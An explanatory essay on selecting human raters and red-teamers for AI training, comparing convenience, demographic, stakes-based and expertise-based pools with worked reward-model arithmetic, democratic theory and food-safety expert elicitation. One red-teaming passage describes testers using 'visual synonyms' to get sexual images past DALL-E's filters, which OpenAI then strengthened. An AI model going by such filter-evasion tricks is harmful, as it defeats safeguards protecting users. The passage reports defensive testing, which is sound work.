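# Choosing human feedback providers by stakes and expertise rather than demographics

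## Feedback pools and the ways to choose their members

A feedback pool is the set of people whose judgements an AI developer collects to train or test a model. Some are raters, who read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Others form a red team, which tries to make the model fail so that the developer can find and fix its faults. Developers often hire both through outside firms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, for instance, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as work the company obtains through data work platforms.

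A developer choosing people to give feedback can take whoever signs up, match the pool to a population by age, sex and region, or look for people who have a stake in the answers or know the subject. The choice matters because people judge differently. To see how their disagreement affects a model, one has to follow an individual rating through training.

### From a rater's choice to a reward model

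Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text until it can plausibly continue any passage. Such a model will also reproduce the abuse and errors in that text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the usual remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. First, raters rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If more than one rater has judged the same output, the developer combines their rankings. The developer then uses these preference data to build a reward model, a second model that assigns a score to any output, including the vast majority that no rater will see. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by the score, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely.

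RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that its author keeps up to date, places it between training on example answers and training on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics. AI models also supply many of the comparisons. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison in 2026 at about a dollar, sometimes above ten, against less than a cent for an AI judgement, and still finds that human data has kept its place in industry. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, and that AI feedback is the reverse. (The "little bias" half holds only if the pool is the right pool, and Lambert lists who the raters are, and how many it takes to represent a population, among the field's open questions.)

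The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, trace its popularity in this role to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, which used human comparisons to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. If the reward model gives answer A the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, then

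$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B))}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. During training, the developer shows the reward model pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and adjusts it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If many people judge a single pair and a share $p$ of them choose A, the best-fitting gap between A's score and the other answer's is $\ln(p/(1-p))$.

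The probability $P$ in the formula can be read in two ways. In the first, each answer has a true worth that raters perceive with noise, so any careful rater will do and more raters give a better measurement. In the second, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calls the canonical one, $P$ is the chance that a rater drawn at random from the population picks A. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) build their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, on the second reading and conclude that, where raters really disagree, fitting a reward model amounts to counting votes. A different group of raters can then give a different result.

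### A hundred raters and ten nurses

Suppose a user asks whether they can crush their elderly father's tablets so that he can swallow them. Answer A is short and warm, and says yes. Answer B is stiffer and warns that crushing a slow-release tablet can deliver the whole dose at once. A hundred raters compare the two answers. The 90 generalists prefer A 60% of the time, and the 10 nurses prefer it 5% of the time.

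Counting every rater once, A collects 54 votes from the generalists and half a vote, on average, from the nurses. That makes 54.5%, a reward gap of about +0.18, and a win for A. Now give the two groups equal weight. A's share becomes the midpoint of 60% and 5%, which is 32.5%, the gap becomes about −0.73, and B wins. Nobody changed their mind. (The tipping point comes when the nurses hold about 18% of the weight.)

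The last training step can enlarge even a small gap of 0.18. In the ideal case, according to Halpern and colleagues, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of A against B by $\exp(\beta \times \text{gap})$, where $\beta$ is how hard the developer pushes the model towards high scores. The last column below is for a model that at first gives the two answers equally often, with $\beta$ set to 10 for illustration.

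| Weighting | Raters preferring A | Reward gap | A's share of the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater counts once | 54.5% | +0.18 | about 86% |
| Each group counts half | 32.5% | −0.73 | below 0.1% |

Real training is more complicated than this, because a reward model learns from many thousands of pairs at once and what it learns from one pair affects how it scores others. These complications don't change the direction of the effect.

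Some common practices weaken a minority further. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers take the majority vote on each pair before training and treat the other votes as noise. In the tablet case, the record would then show only that A is better and leave out the nurses' votes. Strength of preference tends to be lost too. Lambert describes interfaces where raters mark how much better one answer is on an eight-step scale, but notes that developers have still reduced these ratings to a simple choice between the two answers before training the reward model. The vote of a nurse who thinks answer A could kill somebody then counts the same as the vote of a generalist who finds answer B a little cold.

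We know the nurses are right from the story about slow-release tablets, not from the arithmetic. If the two answers had been birthday greetings, the nurses' 5% would have reflected only their taste, and giving ten people half the weight would have been hard to defend. So reweighting has to be justified by something outside the votes, namely what these raters know or stand to lose.

### What a red team does

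Red-teamers provide a different kind of feedback. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured search for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled setting and with the developers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company does this with outside testers. OpenAI first decides which risks to test and who should test them. It then chooses which version of the model to give the testers, with or without its safeguards, and provides instructions and an interface. The testers write prompts and, for each finding, record the prompt, the output, the type of problem, its severity and often their reasons for that rating. Staff use the findings to fix problems and to build automatic tests for later models.

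For example, testers of the speech model GPT-4o found cases where it answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Testers of the image generator DALL-E found that "visual synonyms", harmless words for things that look like forbidden things, got sexual images past the filters. OpenAI strengthened the filters before release.

The team's make-up changes with the model. Ahmad and colleagues list profession, education, gender, age, location and language as things that may vary. OpenAI prioritized fields such as natural science and cybersecurity for the text model GPT-4, and misinformation and bias in images for DALL-E 3.

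If one tester on a red team of fifty gets the model to imitate a user's voice, the fault is real even if the other forty-nine missed it. A red team's findings don't depend on a majority, so the developer needs someone on the team to think of the right thing to try.

### Four ways to fill a pool

*Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026), a study of the organisational choices behind training, lists demographic background, domain expertise and the crowdwork platform among the things a developer decides when selecting raters. The list does not include what the raters stand to gain or lose. Adding this gives four rules of selection.

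In **convenience sampling**, the developer recruits the people who are easiest to reach. The clearest example is an open website. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, Chatbot Arena, where anyone can volunteer to compare the answers of two anonymous models. A crowdwork platform that gives a task to the first hundred people who accept it works in much the same way, except that it pays them.

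**Demographic quotas.** The developer sets a minimum and maximum number of members with each chosen trait, such as being over 65 or living in a certain region, and recruits until the pool meets those limits. This works well with a few traits but badly with many, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Two sexes, four age bands, five regions and three levels of education make 120 combinations, so a pool of 100 people can't include someone from each.

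**Stakes.** The developer looks for people whom the model's behaviour could help or hurt. They have an interest in the sense of "interested party", as a dialysis patient does when asking a chatbot what is safe to eat. Someone who reads about kidney disease only for pleasure doesn't have this kind of interest. A stake doesn't make a person right, and it can bias their judgment, as it might for a salesman at the company that makes the dialysis machine.

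**Domain expertise.** The developer looks for people who know the subject through training, practice or lived experience. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), for example, presents a set of mental-health questions labeled by clinicians. Its analysis uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model with separate parameters for each clinician, so that disagreements among these experts are not averaged out.

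The same person can be selected by any of these methods. A 58-year-old nurse from a rural district, who has diabetes and rates chatbot answers in the evenings for extra money, may be in the pool because she was online when the task appeared, because the quota for rural women over 55 had a gap, because bad advice on insulin could put her in hospital, or because she has given insulin to patients for thirty years. Her judgement of an answer is the same whichever rule selected her, but the rule determines who else is in the pool.

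In practice, people who assemble feedback pools often mix the selection rules unintentionally. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) compared how a text model groups related statements with how stakeholders and experts group them. The researchers recruited participants through their professional network and a partner organisation, and they acknowledge that the panel was demographically homogeneous, made up of educated Westerners from rich democracies. It was intended as a stakeholder panel but recruited as a convenience sample. A comparison between "experts" and "the crowd" can easily also reflect differences in education, nationality and personal ties to the researchers.

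The rules also differ in how easy they are to carry out. Proper sampling requires a sampling frame, which is a list to draw from. Censuses and population registers provide a frame for sampling by age and region, and professional registers provide one for nurses. There is no list of people who could lose income because of a chatbot's advice on benefits, so a recruiter has to go through charities, unions or advice centres, which know only some of these people.

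### Estimating an average and covering a range

Whether a pool is good depends on its purpose. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) distinguish two meanings of "representative" that people often confuse. A sample can reflect the population, with every group in its true proportion, or it can provide coverage, with at least one member of every relevant group, whatever the group's size. Coyne makes nearly the same distinction between representative and diverse pools, and bases the choice on whether raters are there to extend the designers' judgement, give evidence or exercise authority.

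A miniature of the user population is the right pool for estimating an average. If nurses make up 1% of users, the share of all users who prefer answer A in the tablet case is about 59%, and a pool in which nurses hold half the weight misstates it badly. A pool can include extra members of a small group without this error if the developer scales their votes back down afterwards. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an American study of suicide attempts that did this with black, Hispanic and young adult respondents. They also warn that quota and convenience samples are not random, which weakens any inference from them to a population.

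For coverage, what counts is the chance of missing something. If a share $f$ of the population holds a view and the developer draws $n$ people at random, the chance that all of them lack it is

$$(1-f)^n$$

because each draw misses with probability $1-f$. Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, give the textbook case: fourteen interviews have a 95% chance of turning up a view that one person in five holds. Rare views are another matter. With $f$ at 2% and forty people, the chance of missing the view altogether is about 45%, and it takes 149 people to bring it down to 5%. But views cluster. Suppose that in one stratum (a subgroup that the developer samples separately), say carers who give medicines at home, 30% hold the same view. Nine people from that stratum bring the chance of a miss to about 4%.

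A larger simulation in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation* (van Rijnsoever, 2017) supports the same conclusion. It generated artificial populations of 5,000 sources and counted how many a researcher must consult to find every piece of information. With 101 pieces, and an average chance below 10% that a given source held a given piece, random sampling generally took more than 1,000 sources. A researcher who accepted only sources with something new to offer needed about 46, and one who always picked the source with the most to add needed about 20. When the information was common, random sampling did about as well as accepting only sources with something new. The figure of 46 somewhat understates the effort of targeted recruitment, since the simulation did not count the sources that the researcher turned away, and the figure of 20 assumes almost complete knowledge of who knows what. With either targeted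 strategy, the researcher also finds each piece of information only a few times, and so has little basis for telling a rare truth from a mistake.

The formula assumes that draws are independent and that people who hold a view will express it. Real pools break both assumptions. Nine carers from one support group who have discussed the matter may provide far fewer than nine independent views. If only half of the carers who hold a view would say so, a sample of nine misses it 23% of the time instead of 4%. Weller and colleagues analysed 28 sets of interviews and found that ten people produced 95% of the most prominent ideas on a topic when they could list everything they thought of, but only 53% when they could give three responses each. A rater who may only click on A or B can express even less, and the developer can't learn from a click on B that the trouble was a slow-release tablet.

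A developer can also lose the benefit of broad recruitment later on. Coyne calls it self-defeating to choose raters for the range of harms they can recognise and then simply average their judgements. If the developer finds the nine carers but scales their votes back to the carers' share of the population, a view that 2% of people hold gets only 2% of the weight and will hardly affect the reward model. To keep what the carers noticed, the developer has to record it separately from the vote, as a red team records a fault.

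## Arguments about whose judgement should count

Suppose a developer has recruited carers and nurses to give feedback, and one of the nurses rejects an answer that the developer's own staff like. If the developer hired her to apply its rules, it can correct her. If it hired her for her knowledge of medication, her rejection is evidence that the answer may be wrong, and the developer should reconsider it. If she is there to speak for patients, the staff should accept her judgement even if they still disagree.

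### Three jobs a rater can have

Coyne calls these roles extension, evidence and authority. In extension, the simplest of the three, raters stand in for the designers, who can't judge a million outputs themselves. A good rater therefore correctly guesses what the designers would have said. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, when it screened raters for agreement with its researchers.

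Raters who supply evidence tell the designers something the designers don't already know. This can be a fact, such as whether crushing a tablet releases the whole dose, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. For facts, the designers need raters who know the subject, while for opinions they need a sample of the community or people who are good at judging what it thinks.

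If a rater has authority, the developer has a reason to act on the rater's judgement whether or not it is right, much as with an election result. A single paid rater doesn't have this authority. Coyne thinks a group could gain it, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if the developer chose the members at random or to represent the population, and agreed to abide by their decisions.

Each role leads to a different design:

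| Role | Whom to select | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Against the designers' own answers, or by agreement between raters | Majority verdict, with dissent treated as noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | By agreement between raters | Majority verdict, under certain conditions |
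| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of the community | By neither method | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | By neither method | A further moral question, with majority rule as the usual starting point |

The checks differ because agreement among raters is a good sign only when the question has one right answer. If 60% of a community finds a joke offensive, a pool that unanimously calls it offensive misrepresents the community. A developer who scored pools by inter-rater reliability, a measure of how far raters agree beyond chance, would still rate that pool above one that reflected the 60/40 split.

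The case for settling facts by majority vote depends on Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that voters err independently and that each is right more often than not. With 101 independent raters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each rater is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. The generalists in the tablet case were right 40% of the time, so hiring more of them would have made the majority more likely to be wrong.

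Coyne objects to pipelines that mix these roles carelessly. Authority and extension contradict each other. A developer that recruits "representatives" of the public, coaches them with worked examples and drops those who disagree with its staff removes the independence that gave their votes authority. If the company then announces that the public chose the model's behaviour, it may mislead outsiders into partly blaming the public for bad outputs, although the staff kept control throughout. Vague instructions do less obvious harm. Raters told only to make sure that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, common opinion or their own conscience, and some will do each.

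Some mixtures work. Designers may only want to get the facts right, in which case extending their judgement means hiring people who know the facts. Evidence and authority can also go together, as they do in a jury. A developer can surely drop a representative who clicks without reading. The objection applies when the developer uses people's opinions to decide who stays in the pool.

### The case for stakes

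Representation by lottery gives everyone an equal chance of a seat, but another tradition in democratic theory bases a person's say on how a decision affects them. It starts from the all-affected principle, which *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) defines as the view that a person should have a say on a decision if and only if it affects her interests. Robert Goodin endorsed the principle in 2007, even though it seems to imply that everyone in the world belongs in the electorate. The main alternative gives a vote to everyone whom a law binds. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) concludes that this alternative has serious difficulties and might work best as part of the all-affected principle. The all-affected principle is clearly the better fit for chatbots, because they can hurt people without binding them.

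The principle that everyone affected should have a say hardly narrows a pool, since a popular chatbot affects nearly everyone a little. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey narrow it by arguing that power should be proportional to stakes. They define stakes as how far the options differ in their effect on a person's interests, so strong feelings about an issue don't count. They accept equal votes in national elections, where stakes are roughly equal, but think equal votes show disrespect when stakes are plainly unequal, because people with little to lose can then overrule those with a lot to lose.

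Angell and Huseby illustrate this with three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters greatly to a different person, who favours it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If votes are weighted by stake, with 3 for the person most affected and 1 for each of the others, every proposal passes by three to two. Each person then gains 3 once and loses 1 twice, so everyone is better off than if all three had failed.

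Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general version. Let $I_i(x)$ measure how well person $i$ fares under option $x$, and let $f$ be a function that can give extra importance to gains for the worst-off. In a choice between $x$ and $y$, give person $i$ the voting weight

$$w_i = |f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))|$$

If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, $x$ wins exactly when its supporters' weights add up to more than its opponents'. Each person's weight is the size of their gain or loss, so weighted voting picks $x$ exactly when $x$ does more good by this measure, that is, when $\sum_i f(I_i(x)) > \sum_i f(I_i(y))$.

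In the tablet case, suppose that 95 of every 100 people who ask have a father on ordinary tablets, and that the stiff answer with the warning does each of them 1 unit of harm, in irritation. The other five have a father on slow-release tablets, and the cheerful answer does each of them 100 units of harm. The cheerful answer wins by 95 to 5 if everyone counts equally, but the warning wins by 500 to 95 if people are weighted by their stakes.

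This works only if the five know which answer is in their interest. For example, a daughter who has never heard of slow-release tablets will give her 100 units to the answer that harms her father.

Measuring stakes is also hard. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that we often know roughly how large a stake is without knowing which option it favours, so a vote is still worth holding. For example, a recruiter can know that advice about insulin matters a great deal to diabetics without knowing whether they prefer blunt or cautious answers. Supporters of proportionality still disagree about how to measure stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey use a theory of justice that can favour the worst-off, while Angell and Huseby reject that and count only how much the decision affects each person. Some worry that this would give a billionaire with many investments many votes, but Angell and Huseby reply that a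 large sum of money need not amount to a strong interest.

Stakes also change from one pair of options to the next. The diabetic has a lot at stake in an answer about insulin and nothing at stake in a birthday poem. A pool stratified by stakes therefore has to change with the subject, whereas the same demographic sample can be used for every subject. One way around the measurement problem is a rival scheme from Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, which Angell and Huseby criticise. It gives everyone the same total voting power to use where they have most at stake. A developer could imitate this by giving each rater fifty ratings and letting them choose the topics. Raters who exaggerated their stake in one topic would have fewer ratings left for the others.

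Conflict of interest is a deeper problem. David Estlund observes in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003) that selfish voters can skew a result when the favoured group shares unusual interests, but need not if their interests are a random sample of everyone's. A pool chosen for its stakes shares unusual interests by design. Whether this matters depends on the question. If a developer asks landlords what notice the law requires before an eviction, their interest can only make their answers less accurate. If it asks landlords and tenants how far a chatbot should go in helping a tenant resist eviction, the interests on both sides are part of what it needs to weigh, so it must recruit both.

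### The case for knowledge

John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for the educated, and giving ten nurses half the weight in a pool of a hundred applies his idea on a small scale. The best-known recent defender of this idea is the philosopher Jason Brennan. The economist Bryan Caplan reports in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, on Bet On It, that Brennan first argued that badly informed citizens should choose not to vote, and later that they should not be allowed to. Brennan thinks epistocracy, or rule by the well informed, would be at least less unjust than universal suffrage. He responded to the worry that disadvantaged groups would lose their voice by arguing on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016) that a vote does people no good if they use it against their own interests.

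Estlund thinks this reasoning is incomplete. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even if Catholics were right about what the law should be, that wouldn't entitle them to rule everyone else. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he argues that although a doctor knows more than the patient, the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. He holds that expertise can justify power only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including some mistaken ones.

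Caplan replied in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason for ruling than "because there are more of us". Estlund conceded in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people too, and that some bosses are legitimate. Brennan replies that an epistocrat need not claim that experts have a right to rule, only that incompetent people have no right to rule others. Mulligan contends that Estlund's standard would also rule out democracy, since reasonable people can object to democracy too.

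Much of the dispute over whether expertise confers authority doesn't apply to feedback pools, because a nurse who supplies evidence has no authority over anyone. The company can weigh what she says and remains answerable for the model. A developer risks mistaking expertise for authority when it asks specialists to settle a moral question for everyone because they have read more about it.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey draw the line in a similar place. Expertise alone earns no extra votes in their scheme, because knowing a subject doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests. Experts should persuade those who vote. A developer could apply this by showing the generalists a nurse's note on slow-release tablets before they choose. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow one exception, for cases where everyone wants the same outcome and people differ only in what they know. The tablet case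 is one, since nobody wants to poison the father. If raters err independently and a rater is right with probability $p$, the best weight for that rater's vote on a two-way choice is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A nurse who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94. A generalist who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the nurse's vote counts as much as those of about seven such generalists. A generalist who is right only 40% of the time gets −0.41, so the developer does best to count that vote for the other side.

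Using the formula requires knowing $p$, which can be difficult. *Authority and Expertise* bases its case against epistocracy on this difficulty, arguing that an expert's instructions save you no work if finding the expert is as hard as judging the matter yourself. A developer can look a nurse up in a register and test her on questions with known answers, but has no equivalent way to check someone's wisdom about euthanasia.

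Estlund's other argument, the demographic objection, applies even when the expertise is real. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* he grants that education helps people judge well, but points out that educated people may also share traits that make their judgement worse. A literacy test in the old American South would have selected for white people as well as for people who could read. Estlund argues that rebalancing the educated group by race, class and gender would not settle the objection, because a doubter can always name another trait, including some that nobody can measure, such as hidden racism, or suspect one that nobody has thought of yet. The suspicion only has to be reasonable, not true, because he is asking what could justify power over the doubters.

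Doctors might share such a blind spot. Few of them have skipped a dose because they couldn't afford it, so a pool of doctors might undervalue an answer that mentions a cheaper drug. This is a good reason to recruit doctors from varied backgrounds and to add patients, but not to go back to the generalists. A developer gathering evidence needs a pool that does better than the alternatives, and it can find out which pool that is if it can check the answers. If it can't check them, Estlund's doubter is much harder to answer.

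### What people notice from where they stand

Standpoint theory, which the feminist philosopher Sandra Harding did much to develop, offers a different reason for seeking out affected people. It holds that social position shapes what people notice, so marginalised people may see problems that others miss. Barman, Lohse and de Regt apply the idea to raters in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* They give the example of primate research, which long explained social hierarchies mainly by what the males did. This bias came to light only when more women entered the field and paid attention to the females. Coyne relies on the same idea in preferring coverage to exact proportions when a pool is meant to find harms.

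Estlund applies his demographic objection to this argument too. Victims of injustice may understand it better than others do, but it may also have damaged them in ways that cloud their judgement. Rural voters may know things that city voters don't, but they may also be irrationally fond of open spaces. If we can't assume that educated people judge better overall, we can't assume that victims do either.

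This seems right as an objection to extra votes, but it has much less force against a search. A wheelchair user who reports that a chatbot's walking route includes a flight of steps doesn't have to be wise overall, because anyone can check for the steps. Standpoint theory gives a developer good reason to recruit affected people and check what they report, but it doesn't show that their preferences should outweigh everyone else's once the developer has their reports.

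### Does diversity trump ability?

Supporters of mixed groups often cite Lu Hong and Scott Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), which reported that a team picked at random from a diverse population beat a team of the best individual performers. The evidence was a computer simulation and a theorem, which need to be assessed separately.

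In the simulation, searchers look for high ground. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, rebuilt it with 2,000 points in a loop, each with a random height from 1 to 100. A searcher is an ordered set of three different numbers from 1 to 12, such as (12, 4, 5). This one checks the point 12 steps ahead and moves there if it is higher, then does the same with 4 steps and 5 steps, and repeats until none of the three leads higher. The next searcher starts from that point. Groups of nine random searchers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the nine best, and did better in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. The best searchers tended to use the same few numbers, so they got stuck in the same places.

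The theorem rests on much stronger assumptions, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson sets out in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). The theorem assumes that no searcher ever moves to a lower point. Each searcher sometimes stops short of the summit, but at every point below it at least one searcher can still climb. One searcher is the best, and extra copies of a searcher add nothing. No two points can have the same height. Hong and Page left out this last condition, and the theorem is false without it. Together, the assumptions almost immediately imply that all the searchers together always reach the summit, while any number of copies of the best one sometimes fail.

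The theorem then gets to random selection only by assuming an unlimited supply of clones. Thompson explains this with six searchers and a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick every searcher at least once, and a team with all six always succeeds. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly pick the best searcher at least fifty times, so the "best" team is fifty copies of that searcher. No employer chooses between such teams. Thompson also reran the simulation with teams whose members were as different from one another as possible, and they did worse than a typical random team. She concluded that the random teams had succeeded because of their randomness.

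Grim and colleagues later answered part of this, arguing that the missing condition is easy to add and that some diverse teams do regularly beat random ones. Their own criticism is more useful for choosing raters. On a random landscape, the searchers that do best on one problem have no advantage on the next, so they are lucky rather than expert. When the team made the landscape smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar heights, good searchers stayed good across problems, and groups of them usually beat the random groups. An earlier version of the work, *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*, reports that random groups regained their lead when searchers had more numbers to draw on, and that the best groups mixed experts with random members when groups worked together in a different way. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* is more critical and finds that the models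 give no reliable evidence of when diversity wins.

Even a sound version of the argument would apply to only part of the question. In these models diversity means different ways of searching, which a demographic quota may or may not supply. More importantly, the models assume that every searcher can tell a better solution from a worse one. A red team comes close to meeting this assumption, since its members can usually recognise a failure when somebody produces one. But when raters compare answers, the developer uses their judgements to measure quality, and in the tablet case most of the generalists judged the worse answer to be better.

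### Facts, standards and contested values

Coyne recommends splitting what raters judge into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. The answer about crushing tablets contains at least three.

Whether crushing a tablet releases the whole dose is a factual question, so knowledge matters most, and a few pharmacists will answer it better than a large cross-section of the public. Patients and carers can help by reporting what happens at home, such as which tablets people actually crush, but having a stake in the answer does not give anyone's judgement extra weight. Coyne assigns questions about drug doses to the evidence role, arguing that designers know no more than their raters. That is a reason to defer to the raters only if they know more than the designers, and a convenience crowd may not.

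Whether the stiff answer is rude is a matter of community standards. A representative sample is the natural instrument, and the percentages are the finding. Pharmacists have no special insight into manners. The difficulty is to say which community. If the question were whether a word insults deaf people, a national sample would mostly record the opinions of people who can hear, and stakes would be a reason to ask deaf people separately. (Where only taste is at issue, as with a cheerful or a neutral tone, Coyne lets the company please itself, since the product is its own.)

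People's values differ on whether a chatbot should discuss doses at all with a stranger who might be planning an overdose. Pharmacists can say how dangerous the drug is, and people who have lived through a suicidal crisis can say what a refusal feels like, but neither group's knowledge settles how much risk to some users is worth how much help to others. The arguments for authority apply to questions like this, and choosing feedback providers by lottery would produce a different pool from choosing them in proportion to their stakes. A lottery is easier to defend to people who distrust the developer, because nobody has to measure anyone's stakes. Proportionality protects the few people with the most to lose, but it leads to disputes over who they are.

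A developer that collects all three sets of judgements still has to decide how much warmth to give up for a given gain in safety. Coyne treats this as another question to assign to a role, and leaves it open.

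## Expert elicitation panels in risk assessment

Risk assessors often need a number that nobody has measured, such as how fast an ice sheet will melt or how many bacteria will survive a lorry journey. They use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking people who know the subject to give an estimate and say how unsure they are of it. Risk assessors have chosen panels by knowledge for decades. They can test their experts on questions with known answers, so there is some evidence on how well choosing by knowledge works.

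### Profiles before names

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks in food and animal feed for the European Union. EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) explains its procedure through an invented case in which border inspectors have found a new bacterium in an imported food. The task is to estimate what a consignment's bacterial count will be when it reaches the end user, if the count at the border is 100 per gram.

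A steering group words the question before naming any experts. In the example, the group decides that experience of handling this food is worth more than theory about the bacterium, so it asks about contamination levels, which inspectors measure. If it had started with a list of microbiologists, it would probably have asked about growth rates instead.

Next, the group draws up a matrix. The rows list what the panel needs to know: how traders transport the food, how factories process it and what happens to it at the end user's site, in each of the three main importing countries. The columns list the roles of traders, producers, government inspectors and academics. The group also marks each kind of knowledge as essential or desirable. Skill with probabilities is only desirable, because EFSA can teach it. Empty cells show where the group should look for experts, although one person may fill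 several cells and some may stay empty.

The group looks for people only at this stage, searching registers, publications, trade associations and public authorities. It then asks the people it finds to suggest others, a method called snowballing. Snowballing tends to stay inside one network, whose members often share opinions and interests, so EFSA advises asking for "counter-experts" known to disagree with those already on the list. Searching publications can also miss researchers who failed to replicate a finding, because they may never have published the failure. The group collects more names than it needs, sends out a questionnaire and compares the replies with criteria such as five years of relevant experience.

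The invented panel has six members: a trader, a microbiologist, a food scientist, a border inspector and two quality inspectors from different factories. The trader advises on transport and handling but doesn't have to give numbers, because a trader may never have measured the bacterium. Carers could also advise without giving numbers in the tablet case.

EFSA wants a panel to include as wide a range of vested interests as possible, rather than excluding people who have them. This is also the sensible answer to the landlord-and-tenant problem. EFSA admits that an agency may sometimes give someone a seat for balance or credibility rather than for knowledge. If the panel still lacks a view that its members know exists, EFSA suggests asking them to consider it and recording the gap.

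EFSA recommends at least five experts, and more if possible. It quotes Willy Aspinall, who had run more than 20 panels and found 8 to 15 people enough, because adding more hardly changed the findings. That advice applies to estimating a quantity. Twelve people drawn at random would miss a view held by one person in ten 28% of the time, so a small panel can reliably cover a range of views only if the matrix is used to select members who hold them.

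### Reputation and accuracy

EFSA lists job title, confidence, talkativeness, media presence and the reputation of a person's employer as poor signs of expertise. It prefers training, relevant experience and output such as papers, reports or patents.

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether reputation predicts accuracy. They asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions, then compared the predictions with the results. People largely agreed about who the experts were. Self-ratings and peer ratings had a correlation of 0.85 overall, and between 0.67 and 0.94 in each of the five groups. But the rankings were a poor guide to who did well. A developer who asks doctors to name the best doctors may therefore get a consistent answer that is wrong, and high inter-rater reliability won't reveal the mistake.

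Experience helps most in jobs where people find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters learn within a day or so whether it rained, and some studies have found their forecasts well calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. Life insurance underwriters wait years for claims and never learn what happened to the applicants they turned down. EFSA cites a study in which underwriters' risk assessments were about as biased as those of students with no experience of the work. EFSA therefore uses its questionnaire to ask candidates how often and how soon they get feedback on their judgements. The same question would distinguish a ward nurse, who may see a patient's blood pressure drop the same afternoon, from a doctor who gives advice by telephone and never hears how it turned out.

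### Estimate, discuss, estimate again

Burgman and colleagues concluded that advice would be more accurate if it came from broadly defined groups, with structured questions and feedback. The IDEA protocol puts this into practice. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, and Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, gives the order of the rounds:

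1. The organisers recruit a diverse group of experts.
2. Each expert investigates the problem alone and sends in a private estimate.
3. The organisers combine the estimates and give the experts feedback.
4. A facilitator leads a discussion.
5. Each expert makes a second, anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine these into the result.

For every question, the expert states the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values.

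The experts never have to agree. The private first round keeps them from following whoever speaks first or most confidently. The discussion lets them share relevant facts that others may not know, and the anonymous second round lets them change their minds, or refuse to, without being identified. The discussion has to be long enough, because research cited by EFSA shows that groups spend their time on what everyone already knows and get to what only one member knows late, if at all.

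In the tablet case, suppose ten raters include one pharmacist, and seven of the ten prefer the cheerful answer in the first round. The pharmacist then explains slow-release coatings, and in the second round perhaps two still prefer it. If the developer had taken only the first votes, the pharmacist would have been one of three dissenters. If the group had only held an open discussion, it might have followed a confident surgeon who had never heard of the problem.

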